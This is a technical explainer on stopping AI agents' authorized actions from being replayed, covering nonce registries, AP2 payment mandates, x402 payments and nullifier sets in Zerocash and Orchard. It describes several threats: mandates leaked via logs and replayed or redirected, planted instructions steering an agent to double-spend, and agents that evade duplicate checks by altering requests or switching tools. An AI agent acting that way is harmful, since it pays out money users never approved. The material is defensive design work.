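# Nullifier Sets and Nonce Registries for Preventing Replay of AI Agent Actions

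## Replay, double spending and single-use permission for AI agents

Replay means using a valid authorization more times than it allows. Suppose a user approves one transfer of 500 dollars by an AI agent, a program in which a language model acts through software tools. The agent sends the request and the bank moves the money, but the bank's acknowledgement never arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the transfer went through, so it sends the request again. If no system has recorded the first request, the bank moves another 500 dollars that the user did not approve, even though nobody has stolen anything.

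*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish an authorization from a token. An *authorization* is the user's decision that the agent may do something under stated conditions. A *token* is the data the agent presents to represent that permission, such as a signed message or a random string. In the paper's version of the case, each token works only once. The first transfer uses up the first token. When the agent comes back, the issuer, which keeps only a list of used tokens, supplies a new one, and the second transfer goes through because this token is unused. So what matters is how often the agent uses the permission, however many tokens represent it. An *authorization instance* is one decision by a user or issuer to permit an action a stated number of times, whatever tokens represent it.

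The *action gate* is the component that allows or blocks a requested action. It can be a module in the agent's own software, a server between the agent and the bank, or a check at the bank. The *effect* is the change an action makes in the outside world, here the transfer of 500 dollars from one account to another. The *action record* is the log entry of what the agent did and under which authorization. Much of the difficulty arises because one organisation often runs the gate while another carries out the action, so the gate can admit a request and never receive confirmation of whether the money moved.

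### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, lets agents make purchases using signed authority. Google donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's group that now develops the payment side.

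AP2's central object is the *mandate*, a signed statement of what the user has allowed. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two steps. First, the agent drafts the mandate's content, and a "trusted surface", a screen that runs without a language model, shows the draft to the user. Once the user consents, the agent receives and stores the signed mandate. Second, when a *verifier*, such as a merchant or a payment processor, wants proof that the agent may act, the agent presents the mandate. The verifier checks that the mandate is unaltered and covers the action, then returns a signed receipt whether it accepts or refuses.

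In AP2, a purchase requires two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and the Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the money. Each can be open or closed. A closed mandate belongs to one finished transaction. An open mandate holds conditions for a purchase the agent will make while the user is away. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of shoes to buy once the price drops below 100 dollars. An open mandate also contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds a purchase that meets the conditions, it signs a closed mandate with the corresponding private key and hands over both the open and the closed mandate.

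Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, these mandates and receipts can later serve as evidence in a dispute, which makes them a fairly complete action record. They are less effective at limiting how often the agent acts. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* list a threat named "Double Spend", in which an agent approves several checkouts with one open mandate, perhaps because an attacker has planted instructions in text the agent read. The countermeasure relies mostly on the agent, which must not sign a second, overlapping closed mandate until it holds a receipt that rejects the first. Payment companies "MAY" reject overlapping mandates but need not. This reliance on the agent fits poorly with the same document's premise that every agent is a potential attacker, especially because the rule applies to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", the language model.

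In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay simulated repeated and redirected mandates against two verifiers. The first checked only signatures and expiry dates, which is how they read AP2's requirements, and it stopped none of them. The second also recorded used mandates and compared each request with its intended context, and it stopped them all. The perfect scores are not very impressive, since a verifier without memory cannot detect repetition. The paper's more useful observation is that a system can follow the signature rules and still fail to stop replayed mandates.

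### Why a signature cannot show that a message is new

Bhardwaj (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures*, writes signature checking as a function of a message *m*, a signature *π* and the signer's public key *pk*:

Verify(*m*, *π*, *pk*) → true or false

Signature verification is deterministic, so a copy of a signed message gives the same result as the original. A valid signature shows who signed the message and that the text has not changed since. Nothing in the message can show whether the verifier has already received it, because that depends on the verifier's history.

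An expiry date helps a little by setting a *validity window*, the period during which a gate can accept the authorization. AP2 recommends the shortest window that still lets the agent finish its task, but within that window a gate will accept the mandate every time someone presents it. A verifier might instead require the agent to sign a fresh random challenge with every request. The signature proves that the request is new and came from a holder of the agent's key, but not that the permission is unused, because the agent in the 500-dollar story would sign both challenges.

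Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, put the point more generally. A valid credential leaves open whether another agent has already spent the amount, whether an earlier attempt has already succeeded, and whether the user has since withdrawn the permission. Some party has to keep state. In the simplest design each authorization carries a *nonce*, a number or string that the gate should accept only once. The gate keeps a *nonce registry*, a store *S* of the nonces it has already accepted. For a request with nonce *n*, the rule is:

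accept only if Verify(*m*, *π*, *pk*) = true and *n* ∉ *S*; on acceptance, add *n* to *S*

The look-up and the addition must happen as one indivisible step; otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass. *S* should be stored at a point that every request must go through, because a list in the agent's own memory can't stop a replay by a second copy of the agent.

### Chaum's list of spent coins

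Digital money ran into this problem first. Replay in a payment system is called *double spending*, which means using the same coin to pay twice. A coin made of data is easy to copy, and *Compact and Divisible E-Cash with Threshold Issuance* (Rial and Piotrowska, 2023) recounts that the original remedy was to give each coin a unique serial number. The cryptographer David Chaum had proposed electronic cash in a 1983 paper. His August 1992 article for general readers, *Achieving Electronic Privacy*, describes a payment step by step.

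Alice's computer picks a random 100-digit number, long enough that nobody else is likely to pick it. She sends it to her bank, which takes a dollar from her account and signs the number with a key reserved for one-dollar notes. The signed number is the note. When Alice pays at Bob's shop, Bob checks the bank's signature and sends the note to the bank while she waits. The bank checks the signature again and looks the number up in a list of spent notes. If it isn't there, the bank credits Bob's account. If Alice kept a copy and tries to spend it elsewhere, the bank rejects it because the number is already on the list, even though the signature is still valid. The same check prevents a shop from depositing one payment twice.

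This version gives Alice no privacy, since the bank sees the number when it signs the note and again when Bob deposits it. Chaum's remedy was the *blind signature*. Before sending the number, Alice in essence multiplies it by a random factor. The bank signs the disguised number, and Alice divides out the factor, which leaves a valid signature on a number the bank has never seen. Bhardwaj compares this to a signature on a sealed envelope that remains valid for the letter inside. When Bob deposits the note, the bank can still check whether it has already been spent, but it cannot match the note to Alice's withdrawal, even with Bob's help.

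The spent-coin list works the same way in both versions, but blinding stops the bank from tracing an entry to an account. Modern designs differ in the same way. A nonce registry holds plain one-time numbers, which the issuer can usually connect to whoever received them. A *nullifier* is a value that the holder derives from a secret. It is always the same for a given coin or credential, but it does not show which one it belongs to. A *nullifier set* stores every nullifier that holders have revealed so far. Here, *spent records* means either kind of store.

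In 1992, Chaum thought an online look-up was far too expensive for a purchase as small as a newspaper. He and two colleagues proposed an offline variant that identifies a double spender afterwards.

### At most once, at least once, exactly once

Chaum's bank keeps both the list of spent notes and the shops' accounts, so it can mark a note as spent and credit Bob in a single operation. An agent's gate often cannot do this, because someone else runs the bank behind it. Xu and colleagues point out that the store of used authorizations and the tool that carries out the action generally cannot share one transaction. A machine can therefore crash, or a message can be lost, between the entry in the store and the transfer.

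If the agent gets no reply to its 500-dollar transfer request, either the request never reached the bank or the reply was lost. If the agent gives up, the transfer happens *at most once*, so the payee may receive nothing but won't be paid twice. If it repeats the request until it gets a reply, the transfer happens *at least once*, so the payee will receive the 500 dollars but may receive it several times. The user wanted the transfer to happen *exactly once*, which the agent can't guarantee on its own, however long it waits or however often it retries.

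Retrying a payment safely requires the bank's help. The agent, or the gate on its behalf, attaches the same *idempotency key* to every attempt. The bank uses this fixed identifier to recognise a repeated request, and returns the earlier result without changing the accounts again. Xu and colleagues prove that a gate with a reliable store can limit how many times it admits an action, but that this limits how many times the action takes effect only if the receiving service honours the key. When they ran their own system against a service that ignored the key, duplicate effects appeared even though the store had worked correctly.

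Spent records alone therefore ensure only that an action happens at most once. For payments, a missing transfer is usually a better failure than a duplicate, because the user can check the account and repeat a missing transfer, whereas the payee has to return a duplicate. Alqithami (2026) stresses in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that finalised blockchain transactions are irreversible, so the payee's goodwill may be the only remedy there. AP2's rule on receipts also favours a missing payment over a duplicate. If a receipt goes missing, an agent that follows the rule never gets the rejection that would permit another purchase under the same open mandate, so it has to wait or find out what happened.

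### The thief, the copy and the honest retry

A second request may come from a thief. Lan and colleagues describe mandates that leak into debug logs and monitoring traces, where anyone with access to the monitoring system can collect and replay them. Alqithami calls the authority to sign blockchain transactions a bearer asset, meaning that anyone who holds it can use it. A stolen open AP2 mandate is harder to use, because the thief would also need the agent's private key.

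That protection does not stop a copy of the agent, because the copy also has the key. An operator may run the same agent in several processes, or restore it from a backup taken before the transfer. Each copy then holds the same permission and has no record that it has been used. Delegation can cause the same problem without any copying. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two other agents, allowing each to buy one. Each agent stays within its limit, but the user ends up with two items.

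Replays can also come from honest retries, which may well be the most common source. Xu and colleagues gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each uncertain in one of four ways, for a total of 10,152 runs. In 39.8 percent of the runs, the agent made an equivalent request again. The rate was 58 percent after a lost acknowledgement, as in the 500-dollar transfer, and 24 percent after a restart or a handover to another agent. Something went wrong in every run by design, so these rates do not estimate how often agents pay twice in ordinary use.

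All of these can look identical at the gate, because in each case a valid authorization arrives for the second time. A thief should get a refusal, but an honest agent needs to learn that the first attempt succeeded, because otherwise it may keep looking for another way to finish the job. Zhou and Zhang warn that after a timeout, an agent may change the arguments, split the request in two or switch to a different tool, so the new attempt no longer carries the old one's identifier.

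Using a simple list of spent numbers to control an agent's actions requires several design decisions. The designer has to choose whether the gate recognises a second use with plain nonces or with nullifiers, when two differently worded requests count as the same action, and whether the gate must block reuse beforehand or it is enough to identify the culprit later. The records also raise questions about who can use them to reconstruct an agent's history, how large they grow, and when the operator, the organisation that runs the agent or the gate, can safely delete an entry. Several operators may need to enforce the same list, and any of them may lose it, restore an old version or be unable to reach it when a decision is needed. Chaum's bank dealt in identical one-dollar notes and kept the accounts itself, so it is an open question how much of its method still works when the action to be done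 only once is deleting a file.

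## How a nonce registry stops a second use

Checking a nonce is one step in a longer procedure, and the order of the steps matters. Lan and colleagues set out such a procedure for AP2 payments. Their action gate sits between the agents and the merchants' servers, and agents can reach a merchant only through it.

### One request, from arrival to payment

Suppose an agent sends the gate a mandate to pay a shop 40 dollars.

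1. The gate verifies the signature on the mandate and stops if it is invalid.
2. It compares the mandate's timestamp with its own clock and rejects the mandate if it is older than the validity window Δt, for instance 60 seconds.
3. It checks that the request matches what the mandate authorizes.
4. It tries to insert the mandate's nonce into the registry, and rejects the request if the nonce is already there.
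5. It forwards the payment to the shop.

To check the match, the gate uses a hash, a short fingerprint of some data. The signed mandate contains one that covers the circumstances in which the agent may use it:

*H* = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining text end to end. The gate repeats the hash calculation for the request it receives, using the logged-in agent, the merchant it is trying to reach and the operation it asks for. If the two hashes differ, someone is using the mandate for a different task or at a different merchant. The four fields are a minimum, and an operator can add others. An implementation also needs clear separators between the fields, because otherwise task 1 with agent 23 and task 12 with agent 3 both begin with "123".

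The gate inserts the nonce after the other checks because inserting it uses up the authorization. If the gate inserted it first, anyone who had seen the nonce could send it with a forged signature and use up a mandate that the agent still needed. But the gate must insert the nonce before it forwards the payment. If it forwarded the payment and crashed before recording the nonce, a retry would pay the shop again. If it records the nonce first, the same crash may leave the nonce used and the shop unpaid, but a retry can't pay the shop twice, which is the at-most-once guarantee.

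### Two workers and one nonce

A busy gate runs several workers, processes that handle requests in parallel and share one registry. Suppose a programmer writes the nonce check as two commands, a look-up and then an insertion, and two copies of the 40-dollar request arrive a millisecond apart.

| Time | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | looks up nonce 7f3a, finds nothing | |
| 1 ms | | looks up nonce 7f3a, finds nothing |
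| 2 ms | inserts 7f3a | |
| 3 ms | forwards the payment | inserts 7f3a, which changes nothing |
| 4 ms | | forwards the payment |

Each worker has followed its instructions, and the shop receives 80 dollars. Making the code faster narrows the gap between look-up and insertion but doesn't close it, and a thief can exploit it by sending a hundred copies at once.

The remedy is a single command that inserts the nonce only if it is absent and reports whether it did so.

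| Time | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | "insert 7f3a if absent" succeeds | |
| 1 ms | | "insert 7f3a if absent" fails |
| 2 ms | forwards the payment | rejects the request |

Programmers call such a command *atomic* because no other operation can come between its parts. Lan and colleagues' procedure uses SetNX, short for "set if not exists", a command familiar from the in-memory database Redis. If two requests arrive at the same instant, the store still handles one before the other, so exactly one worker succeeds.

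This works as long as all the workers see the same store. If an operator spreads the registry over several servers, the servers must also agree on the order of insertions. A *linearizable store* guarantees this because it behaves as if every operation took effect at one instant in a single order. Lan and colleagues assume such strong consistency when they explain their perfect scores, but a real store may lose it when a backup server takes over.

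### Counters, windows and random nonces

The simplest registry is a counter. Each account numbers its requests 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the gate stores only the next number it will accept. Ordinary Ethereum accounts work this way. A *sliding window* relaxes the order. The gate stores the highest number it has accepted, plus one bit for each of the numbers just below it to show whether it has seen that number. Network encryption protocols such as IPsec use sliding windows because packets often arrive out of order. In a third design, the sender picks a long random nonce for each request, and the gate keeps a set of all the nonces it has accepted, deleting each one after its authorization has safely expired.

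The difference shows when an agent signs requests 5, 6 and 7 at once and the network delivers them as 6, 7, 5.

| Design | What the gate stores | What happens to 6, 7, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | one number per account | 6 and 7 wait or fail until 5 arrives |
| Sliding window | one number and a short row of bits per account | all three pass, but a request that falls behind the window fails even if nobody has used it |
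| Random nonces with expiry | one entry per accepted request | all three pass, in any order |

Lan and colleagues also describe their registry as a sliding window, but theirs slides over time. It is a set of nonces with expiry.

A counter works well for a single agent that makes one payment after another. Its storage doesn't grow, and the gate never has to decide when to delete an entry. It is a poor fit for agents that work in parallel, because one lost request blocks every request after it, and all copies of the agent have to agree on which copy uses which number.

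Requiring agreement on the next number can also stop some duplicate payments. Suppose an operator restores two copies of an agent from the same backup and both decide to pay the same invoice. Both may sign request 5, and the gate will accept only one. With random nonces, each copy would draw a different nonce and the gate would accept both payments. But the counter would also block one of two different payments if both copies signed them as request 5. The rejected copy may also sign the duplicate payment again as request 6, which gives it a new nonce for an approval that has already been used.

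### EIP-3009 and agent payments through x402

Agents already use random nonces on a large scale on blockchains. *x402* is a protocol for paying for web requests. When an agent requests paid data, the server replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and the agent repeats its request with a signed payment. One common way to make the payment is EIP-3009, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal that sets a standard for tokens such as USDC, a digital dollar.

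Under EIP-3009, the payer signs an authorization with six fields: the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the earliest and latest times at which the payment is valid, and a random 32-byte nonce. In an example from the developer documentation of Avalanche, a blockchain platform, an agent pays one cent in USDC with an authorization valid for 65 seconds. The merchant's server passes the authorization to a *facilitator*, a service that submits payments to the blockchain. The facilitator calls the USDC *contract*, a program on the blockchain that records everyone's USDC balance. The contract checks the signature, the times and the nonce, then marks the nonce as used and transfers the cent.

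The contract marks the nonce as used and moves the money in one blockchain transaction, so either both happen or neither does. In this respect the contract is like Chaum's bank, which kept both the accounts and the list of spent notes. The blockchain also puts all transactions in one order, so two facilitators that submit the same authorization cannot both succeed.

The registry also helps an agent find out whether its payment went through. EIP-3009's authorizationState function takes a payer's address and a nonce and returns true if the nonce has been used. An agent that never received a reply can call it before deciding whether to try again, a check the agent in the 500-dollar story did not have. If the function still returns false after the authorization expires, the payment can no longer happen. If it returns true, the payment went through, unless the payer cancelled the authorization,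 which also uses up the nonce.

The guarantee covers only the payment. x402's *Exact Scheme* lists seven checks to run before settlement, including "Verify nonce is not used" and a trial run of the transfer. None of them marks the nonce as used, because that happens only when the facilitator submits the payment. A merchant that delivers its data between the checks and settlement therefore has the two-worker problem again. Two requests with the same authorization can both pass the checks, so the merchant delivers twice but the contract pays it only once. Avalanche advises merchants to keep track of transaction hashes, the identifiers of completed payments, so that they do not fulfil the same one again. In effect, the merchant needs a second registry to prevent duplicate deliveries. Also, not every x402 payment uses EIP-3009. The facilitator of Fireblocks, a digital-asset company, settles four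 kinds of transfer, with their own formats.

EIP-3009 uses random nonces so that payers can make payments in parallel. Its successor, *ERC-7758*, contrasts them with the sequential nonces of a related standard, EIP-2612, and lists among their benefits that transactions don't fail for arriving out of order. However, random nonces take more storage. *ERC-8248*, which proposes a scheme that needs less, draws on 4,403,045 USDC authorizations from 80,374 payers over 60 days on Base, an Ethereum-based network. The busiest payer sent 81,731 authorizations to a single recipient. With random nonces, each one took up its own storage slot. A bitmap, which packs 256 nonces into one slot as single bits, would have needed 320 slots, and a counter would have needed one.

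*ERC-8248* proposes separate counters under separate keys, so that an agent could run several sequences of payments in parallel without a delay in one holding up the others. This suits customers who repeatedly pay the same seller, as 17 of the 20 busiest payers did. The other three were marketplaces or aggregators that paid thousands of recipients, and separate counters save much less for them. These 20 are hardly typical, since the average payer in the data made about 55 payments in two months.

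### The eBay study of AP2

A February 2026 study by Lan and colleagues names four threats. In a *same-context replay*, a valid mandate is submitted again at the same merchant, possibly just by a retry loop. In a *cross-context replay*, someone redirects the mandate to another merchant or task. The other two threats concern how an attacker gets a mandate, either because it contains more detail than its recipients need and so leaks, or because it appears in logs. An attacker who has a mandate can only repeat or redirect it, so the experiments test the two kinds of replay.

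The evaluation was entirely simulated, with a Python program as the gate, simulated agent traffic, and a mock merchant server. No real payment company or AP2 deployment took part. The full gate stopped every attack, while the baseline without a registry stopped none. In the 5,000-request test of leaked mandates, the gate also rejected no legitimate requests.

In an ablation that switched off one mechanism at a time, a gate that stored nonces but did not check the context stopped same-merchant replays but missed redirected mandates. A gate that checked the context but stored no nonces stopped redirected mandates but missed same-merchant replays.

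If all merchants share one nonce registry and the agent has already used its mandate at shop A, shop B will refuse a thief who presents the same mandate. Nonces alone fail to stop this kind of redirection if the thief reaches shop B before the agent reaches shop A, or if each shop has its own registry. The paper does not say which case it simulated. Either can happen in practice, and the first is worse because the thief's payment goes through and the honest agent's request then looks like the replay.

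The gate added about 3.8 milliseconds to each request at 10,000 transactions a second. A breakdown totaling 3.7 milliseconds attributes 2.5 to the signature check, 1.0 to the registry and 0.2 to the context check. The registry therefore takes less time than the signature check, which every verifier has to do anyway. The throughput figure deserves more caution, because 10,000 signature checks a second at 2.5 milliseconds each would keep about 25 processor cores busy, and Lan and colleagues do not say what hardware they used. The times also barely change between 100 and 10,000 requests a second, which is unusual for a real system under load.

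They also measured how large the registry gets, and concluded that its size depends on peak concurrency and not on the total number of past transactions. They tried windows of 5, 30, 60 and 300 seconds at 10,000 requests a second, and memory levelled off at about 12 megabytes. But each run lasted only 10 seconds. No run could produce more than 100,000 nonces, so the curve had to go flat for every window longer than that. In steady operation the number of entries is roughly

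entries ≈ requests per second × window in seconds

The reported figures imply about 120 bytes per nonce, so a 60-second window needs about 72 megabytes and a 300-second window about 360, both of which fit easily on an ordinary server. The central claim that old transactions drop out of the registry still holds, but the 12-megabyte figure reflects the length of the test.

### What AP2 requires now

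Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026, two months after the eBay study. This version still generally leaves it to the agent to ensure that a mandate is used only once, and its verification rules do not require merchants and payment companies to check whether they have already received the mandate.

The exception is an AP2 *Payment Mandate* that lets an agent pay repeatedly, say monthly and at most 12 times, or up to a total budget. The verifier has to keep track of earlier payments to evaluate such a condition. It is a little odd that a mandate for a single payment does not require this tracking. The budget rule is also open to the two-worker problem. The verifier adds the new amount to the sum of earlier payments, approves if the result is within the limit, and then records the new total. If two requests for 600 dollars arrive together under a budget of 1,000, the verifier can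 read an earlier sum of zero for both and approve them. The check and the update have to be one atomic step here as well, which AP2 does not state.

Version 0.2 helps prevent redirection by tying each mandate to its purchase. A merchant must check that the mandate contains the hash of the checkout it has just offered, and AP2 requires every payment mandate to refer to its checkout. A verifier that follows these rules should catch many of the redirected mandates that the eBay baseline let through. These rules also help somewhat against repetition. Every checkout session has a unique identifier, according to *AP2 Mandates* from UCP, the shopping protocol that AP2 works with. A merchant that completes each checkout only once will therefore refuse a second copy of the same closed mandate, using its order database as a registry.

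A registry of the nonces in closed mandates would not stop an agent from using one open mandate for two different checkouts, perhaps at two merchants, because the agent signs a new closed mandate, with a new nonce, for each. To prevent this, a payment company would have to record the open mandate itself as used.

AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests a check on the agent's side instead. The language model does not hold the signing key but calls a tool, whose deterministic code inspects each closed mandate before signing it. If that code also records which open mandates it has already used, it acts as a small registry. This could work well even for several copies of an agent, provided that they all use the same signing service. If each copy has its own key file and its own memory, the check cannot stop one copy from reusing an open mandate that another has already used. A merchant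 or bank cannot tell from the signature which arrangement the operator has chosen.

### A reservation table for infrastructure changes

The same method works for actions other than payments. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, June 2026) describes a broker that controls agents' changes to cloud infrastructure, such as opening a port in a firewall. A separate approval service examines each proposed change and signs a certificate for it. Only the broker has the authority to make changes, and the cloud platform rejects changes from anyone else.

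Each certificate has an identifier and a nonce. Before the broker obtains credentials for the change, it inserts both into a PostgreSQL database table, along with the time of the reservation. The identifier and nonce together form the table's *primary key*, so the database rejects a second row with the same pair. The programmer doesn't have to write a separate look-up. If two workers try to insert the same pair at the same moment, only one succeeds.

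The broker also checks more than a payment gate does. It compares the operation, its target and its parameters with the certificate. It then queries the cloud platform to see whether the target has changed since the approval, because a rule that was safe when the approval service examined it may be unsafe an hour later.

He and Yu tested the prototype partly on live Amazon services. The reservation took a median of 3.2 milliseconds, and 5.1 at the 99th percentile. In total, the broker added 28 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, and 137 milliseconds to a firewall change at Amazon. Most of the delay came from querying the current state and obtaining credentials. In a separate test with injected attacks, the broker refused all 1,000 replayed certificates. Throughput on Kubernetes peaked at 820 requests a second, limited mainly by how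 fast PostgreSQL could commit transactions. Few organisations change their firewalls that often, though the rate is far below the 10,000 requests a second in the eBay simulation.

The broker treats a reservation as final even if the change never happens. If it crashes after reserving the nonce but before calling the cloud platform, the agent must get a new certificate from the approval service. If the broker crashes later, the change may or may not have taken effect. The broker therefore sends every change with an idempotency key derived from the certificate's identifier and nonce, and after a restart it uses this key to look up the outcome on the platform. In He and Yu's simulation of 50 crashes, no change took place in the 25 that came before the call, and in the other 25 the broker recovered the correct outcome without repeating the change. If a platform offers no such look-up, the broker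 counts the certificate as used.

Single use applies only to the certificate, not to the credentials the broker obtains with it. Amazon's temporary credentials last at least 900 seconds, and the reservation table doesn't limit how often someone can use them during that time. He and Yu restrict the credentials to the approved operation and resource and send requests through a proxy that checks the details. If a credential leaked, those restrictions would be the only protection for up to 15 minutes.

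## How a nullifier set stops a second use

A nonce registry usually shows which account has used which nonce. EIP-3009, for example, records the payer's address with the nonce on a public blockchain, so anyone can list an agent's payments. Chaum's blind signatures would hide the link between account and payment, but they need a bank. A nullifier set hides that link without a bank, and anyone can still read the set and check it for repeats.

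### A coin with a hidden serial number

In *Zerocash* (2014), Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues designed a private currency on top of a public *ledger*, a list of transactions that every participant can read and nobody can erase. In the simplest version, every coin is worth one bitcoin. The design relies on two cryptographic tools.

To make a *commitment* to a message, Alice feeds the message and a random number *r* into a function and publishes the result. Nobody can work out the message from the result, and Alice can't later claim she committed to a different one. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Zerocash uses zk-SNARKs, short proofs that anyone can check without contacting the person who made them.

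To make a coin, Alice's computer picks a random serial number *sn* and a random *r*, and calculates

cm = Commit(*sn*, *r*)

Alice posts *cm* on the ledger and pays one bitcoin into a shared pool. Other people do the same, so the ledger soon holds a long list of commitments. To spend the coin, she reveals *sn* and adds a zero-knowledge proof that she knows an *r* for which Commit(*sn*, *r*) is on the list. The network checks the proof and searches all earlier spends for *sn*. It discards the transaction if it finds a match; otherwise it releases the bitcoin, and *sn* stays on the ledger.

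The coin's serial number, *sn*, is now called a nullifier. Other people see a commitment go onto the ledger and later see a serial number, but matching the two would require finding *r*, which is infeasible. If ten thousand people have made coins, the spender could be any of them.

Since nobody can tell which commitments belong to spent coins, the network can never remove a commitment from the list. To keep the proofs manageable, Zerocash condenses the list into a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. Alice proves that her commitment lies somewhere under that hash. Each extra level doubles the number of coins the tree can hold, so 64 levels hold 2⁶⁴ coins.

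This version runs into trouble when Alice wants to pay Bob. If she gives him the coin by telling him *sn* and *r*, she still knows both. She would recognise *sn* when Bob spends the coin, and she could spend it before he does. Ben-Sasson and colleagues therefore derive the serial number from a secret key that only the coin's owner has:

*sn* = PRF(secret key, ρ)

A *PRF*, or pseudorandom function, gives results that look random to anyone without the key. Alice picks the random value ρ when she makes a coin for Bob, and the coin's commitment fixes ρ. But she doesn't have Bob's key, so she can't calculate *sn*.

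Bob's proof must now show that the coin's commitment is in the tree, that he knows the secret key for the coin's address, and that *sn* was correctly computed from that key and ρ. It must also show that the new coins are worth as much as the old one, because this version allows coins of any amount. The condition on *sn* prevents double spending, since without it Bob could make up a new serial number each time and spend the same coin repeatedly.

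### Orchard's formula and what a nullifier must guarantee

Each coin must have exactly one valid nullifier, or its owner could spend it again by producing another. Different coins must have different nullifiers, or spending one would block the other. The nullifier must be impossible to calculate without the owner's secret, because anyone else who could calculate it could track the coin or, in some designs, use it up.

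Orchard shows how much work it takes to get all of this at once. Zcash, the currency that grew out of Zerocash, introduced it in 2022 as its main system for private payments. Orchard's word for a coin is a *note*. The formula in Orchard's *Nullifiers* is

*nf* = Extract([(*F*(nk, ρ) + ψ) mod *p*] *G* + cm)

*G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. The notation [*k*] *G* means adding *G* to itself *k* times. A computer can do this quickly, but it can't feasibly recover *k* from the result.

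| Part | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| nk | the owner's secret nullifier key | keeps everyone else from calculating the nullifier |
| ρ | a value that no other note has | keeps the nullifiers of different notes apart |
| *F* | a pseudorandom function | disguises ρ from anyone without nk |
| ψ | a random number from the sender | hides the note from outsiders, even if they could recover *k* |
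| cm | the note's commitment | ties the nullifier to the note's contents |
| Extract | a function that keeps only the point's x-coordinate | halves the nullifier's length |

Orchard uses the nullifier set to make each note's ρ unique. Every action spends one note and creates another, and the new note takes the old note's nullifier as its ρ. The network accepts each nullifier only once, so no two notes can have the same ρ.

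The commitment cm guards against the Faerie Gold attack, in which a dishonest payer sends two notes that share a nullifier. Both look valid when they arrive, but the recipient can spend only one. Orchard's designers considered a formula without cm that needed less computation, but found that an attacker who knew the recipient's nk could search for a ψ that cancelled out *F*(nk, ρ) and so make the nullifiers of two notes collide.

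A note also has only one nullifier, because its commitment fixes everything in the formula. The commitment contains ρ, ψ and the owner's address, and only one nk is possible for that address. The ledger then has to reject repeated nullifiers. *Spend Descriptions*, from the documentation of Penumbra, another private blockchain, extends this rule to two spends in the same transaction, which a search of earlier transactions would miss. Zebra, a program that runs Zcash nodes, enforces the same rule. It treats nullifiers from Zcash's different private pools as separate even when their bits are identical.

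All of this depends on the *circuit*, the set of equations that a proof must satisfy. On 29 May 2026, Taylor Hornby of Shielded Labs found that Orchard's circuit could accept proofs of false statements, according to Galaxy, a digital-asset firm. The flaw had been there since Orchard's launch four years earlier. An attacker could have used it to forge money, or to steal an existing note by forging the owner's authorization, according to the advisory in OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities. The owner might have noticed a theft only when they couldn't spend the note because its nullifier was already on the ledger, and even then it would have looked much like the result of a stolen key. A nullifier set can't detect a false proof, since the look-up tests only for repetition. Zcash launched a replacement pool with a corrected circuit on 28 July and restricted Orchard to withdrawals, as reported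 in The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026).

### Why a proof alone can be replayed

A zero-knowledge proof sounds like a stronger credential than a signature, but a copied proof passes the check just as a copied signature does.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype in which an agent proves to a gateway that its request satisfies a policy, without revealing the private attributes that make it eligible. The gateway's rule for a public statement *x* and a proof π amounts to this:

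accept only if Verify(*x*, π) = true, *n* ∉ *N*, and *t* lies within the validity window

This works like the nonce registry, with a proof in place of the signature. Here *n* is the nonce, *N* is the registry and *t* is a timestamp. The statement *x* must include *n* and *t*. If the proof did not cover the nonce, a thief could copy the proof, attach a new nonce and have the copy accepted.

Storing old proofs instead of nonces would not help much, because a prover mixes fresh randomness into each proof. An agent can make any number of different-looking proofs of the same statement, and a gate that compared them would find no repeats. An agent that can choose its own nonces can also get around the registry by making a new proof with a new nonce. The registry then stops an outsider who has intercepted a request, but not the agent or a copy of it. A nonce limits the holder only if the issuer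 has fixed it in advance. With a nullifier, the circuit forces the same value into every proof from one credential, so making a new proof does not give the holder a second use.

Other details of a request need the same protection. Without a safeguard, someone who saw a pending Zerocash transaction could change the payout address and submit the altered version. Ben-Sasson and colleagues prevent this by having the spender sign the whole transaction with a single-use key, which the proof ties to the coins' secret keys.

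Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández bound the chance of a successful replay by the probability of forging a proof plus the probability that the gateway fails to maintain its store. Cryptography can make forgery negligible, but the store's reliability depends on ordinary engineering. They also warn that a valid proof does not ensure that the system then carries out the request it covers. An agent could prove that it may read a file and then delete the file, unless another component controls what happens next.

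### ERC-8380's single-use credentials

*ERC-8380* (Fatonie, Firdani and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Ethereum standard that joins the nullifier to the action. The idea came from LadingLogic, a trade-finance network in which a program called an *orchestrator* delegates high-stakes work to specialised agents. The authors wanted to stop a copied agent from using its credential a second time.

The proposal is at an early stage. Fatonie posted it on an Ethereum forum on 5 August 2026, and on 17 August the group opened a draft pull request to add it to Ethereum's collection of standards. It had the same status when last recorded, in late August. *ERC-8354*, a related proposal by Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad (2026) for proving that an agent's action complies with a secret policy, is further along and appears on Ethereum's official site as a draft.

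Take an orchestrator that wants an agent to pay a carrier 2,000 dollars. Under ERC-8380, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The orchestrator derives a secret number, the *salt*, for this one credential.
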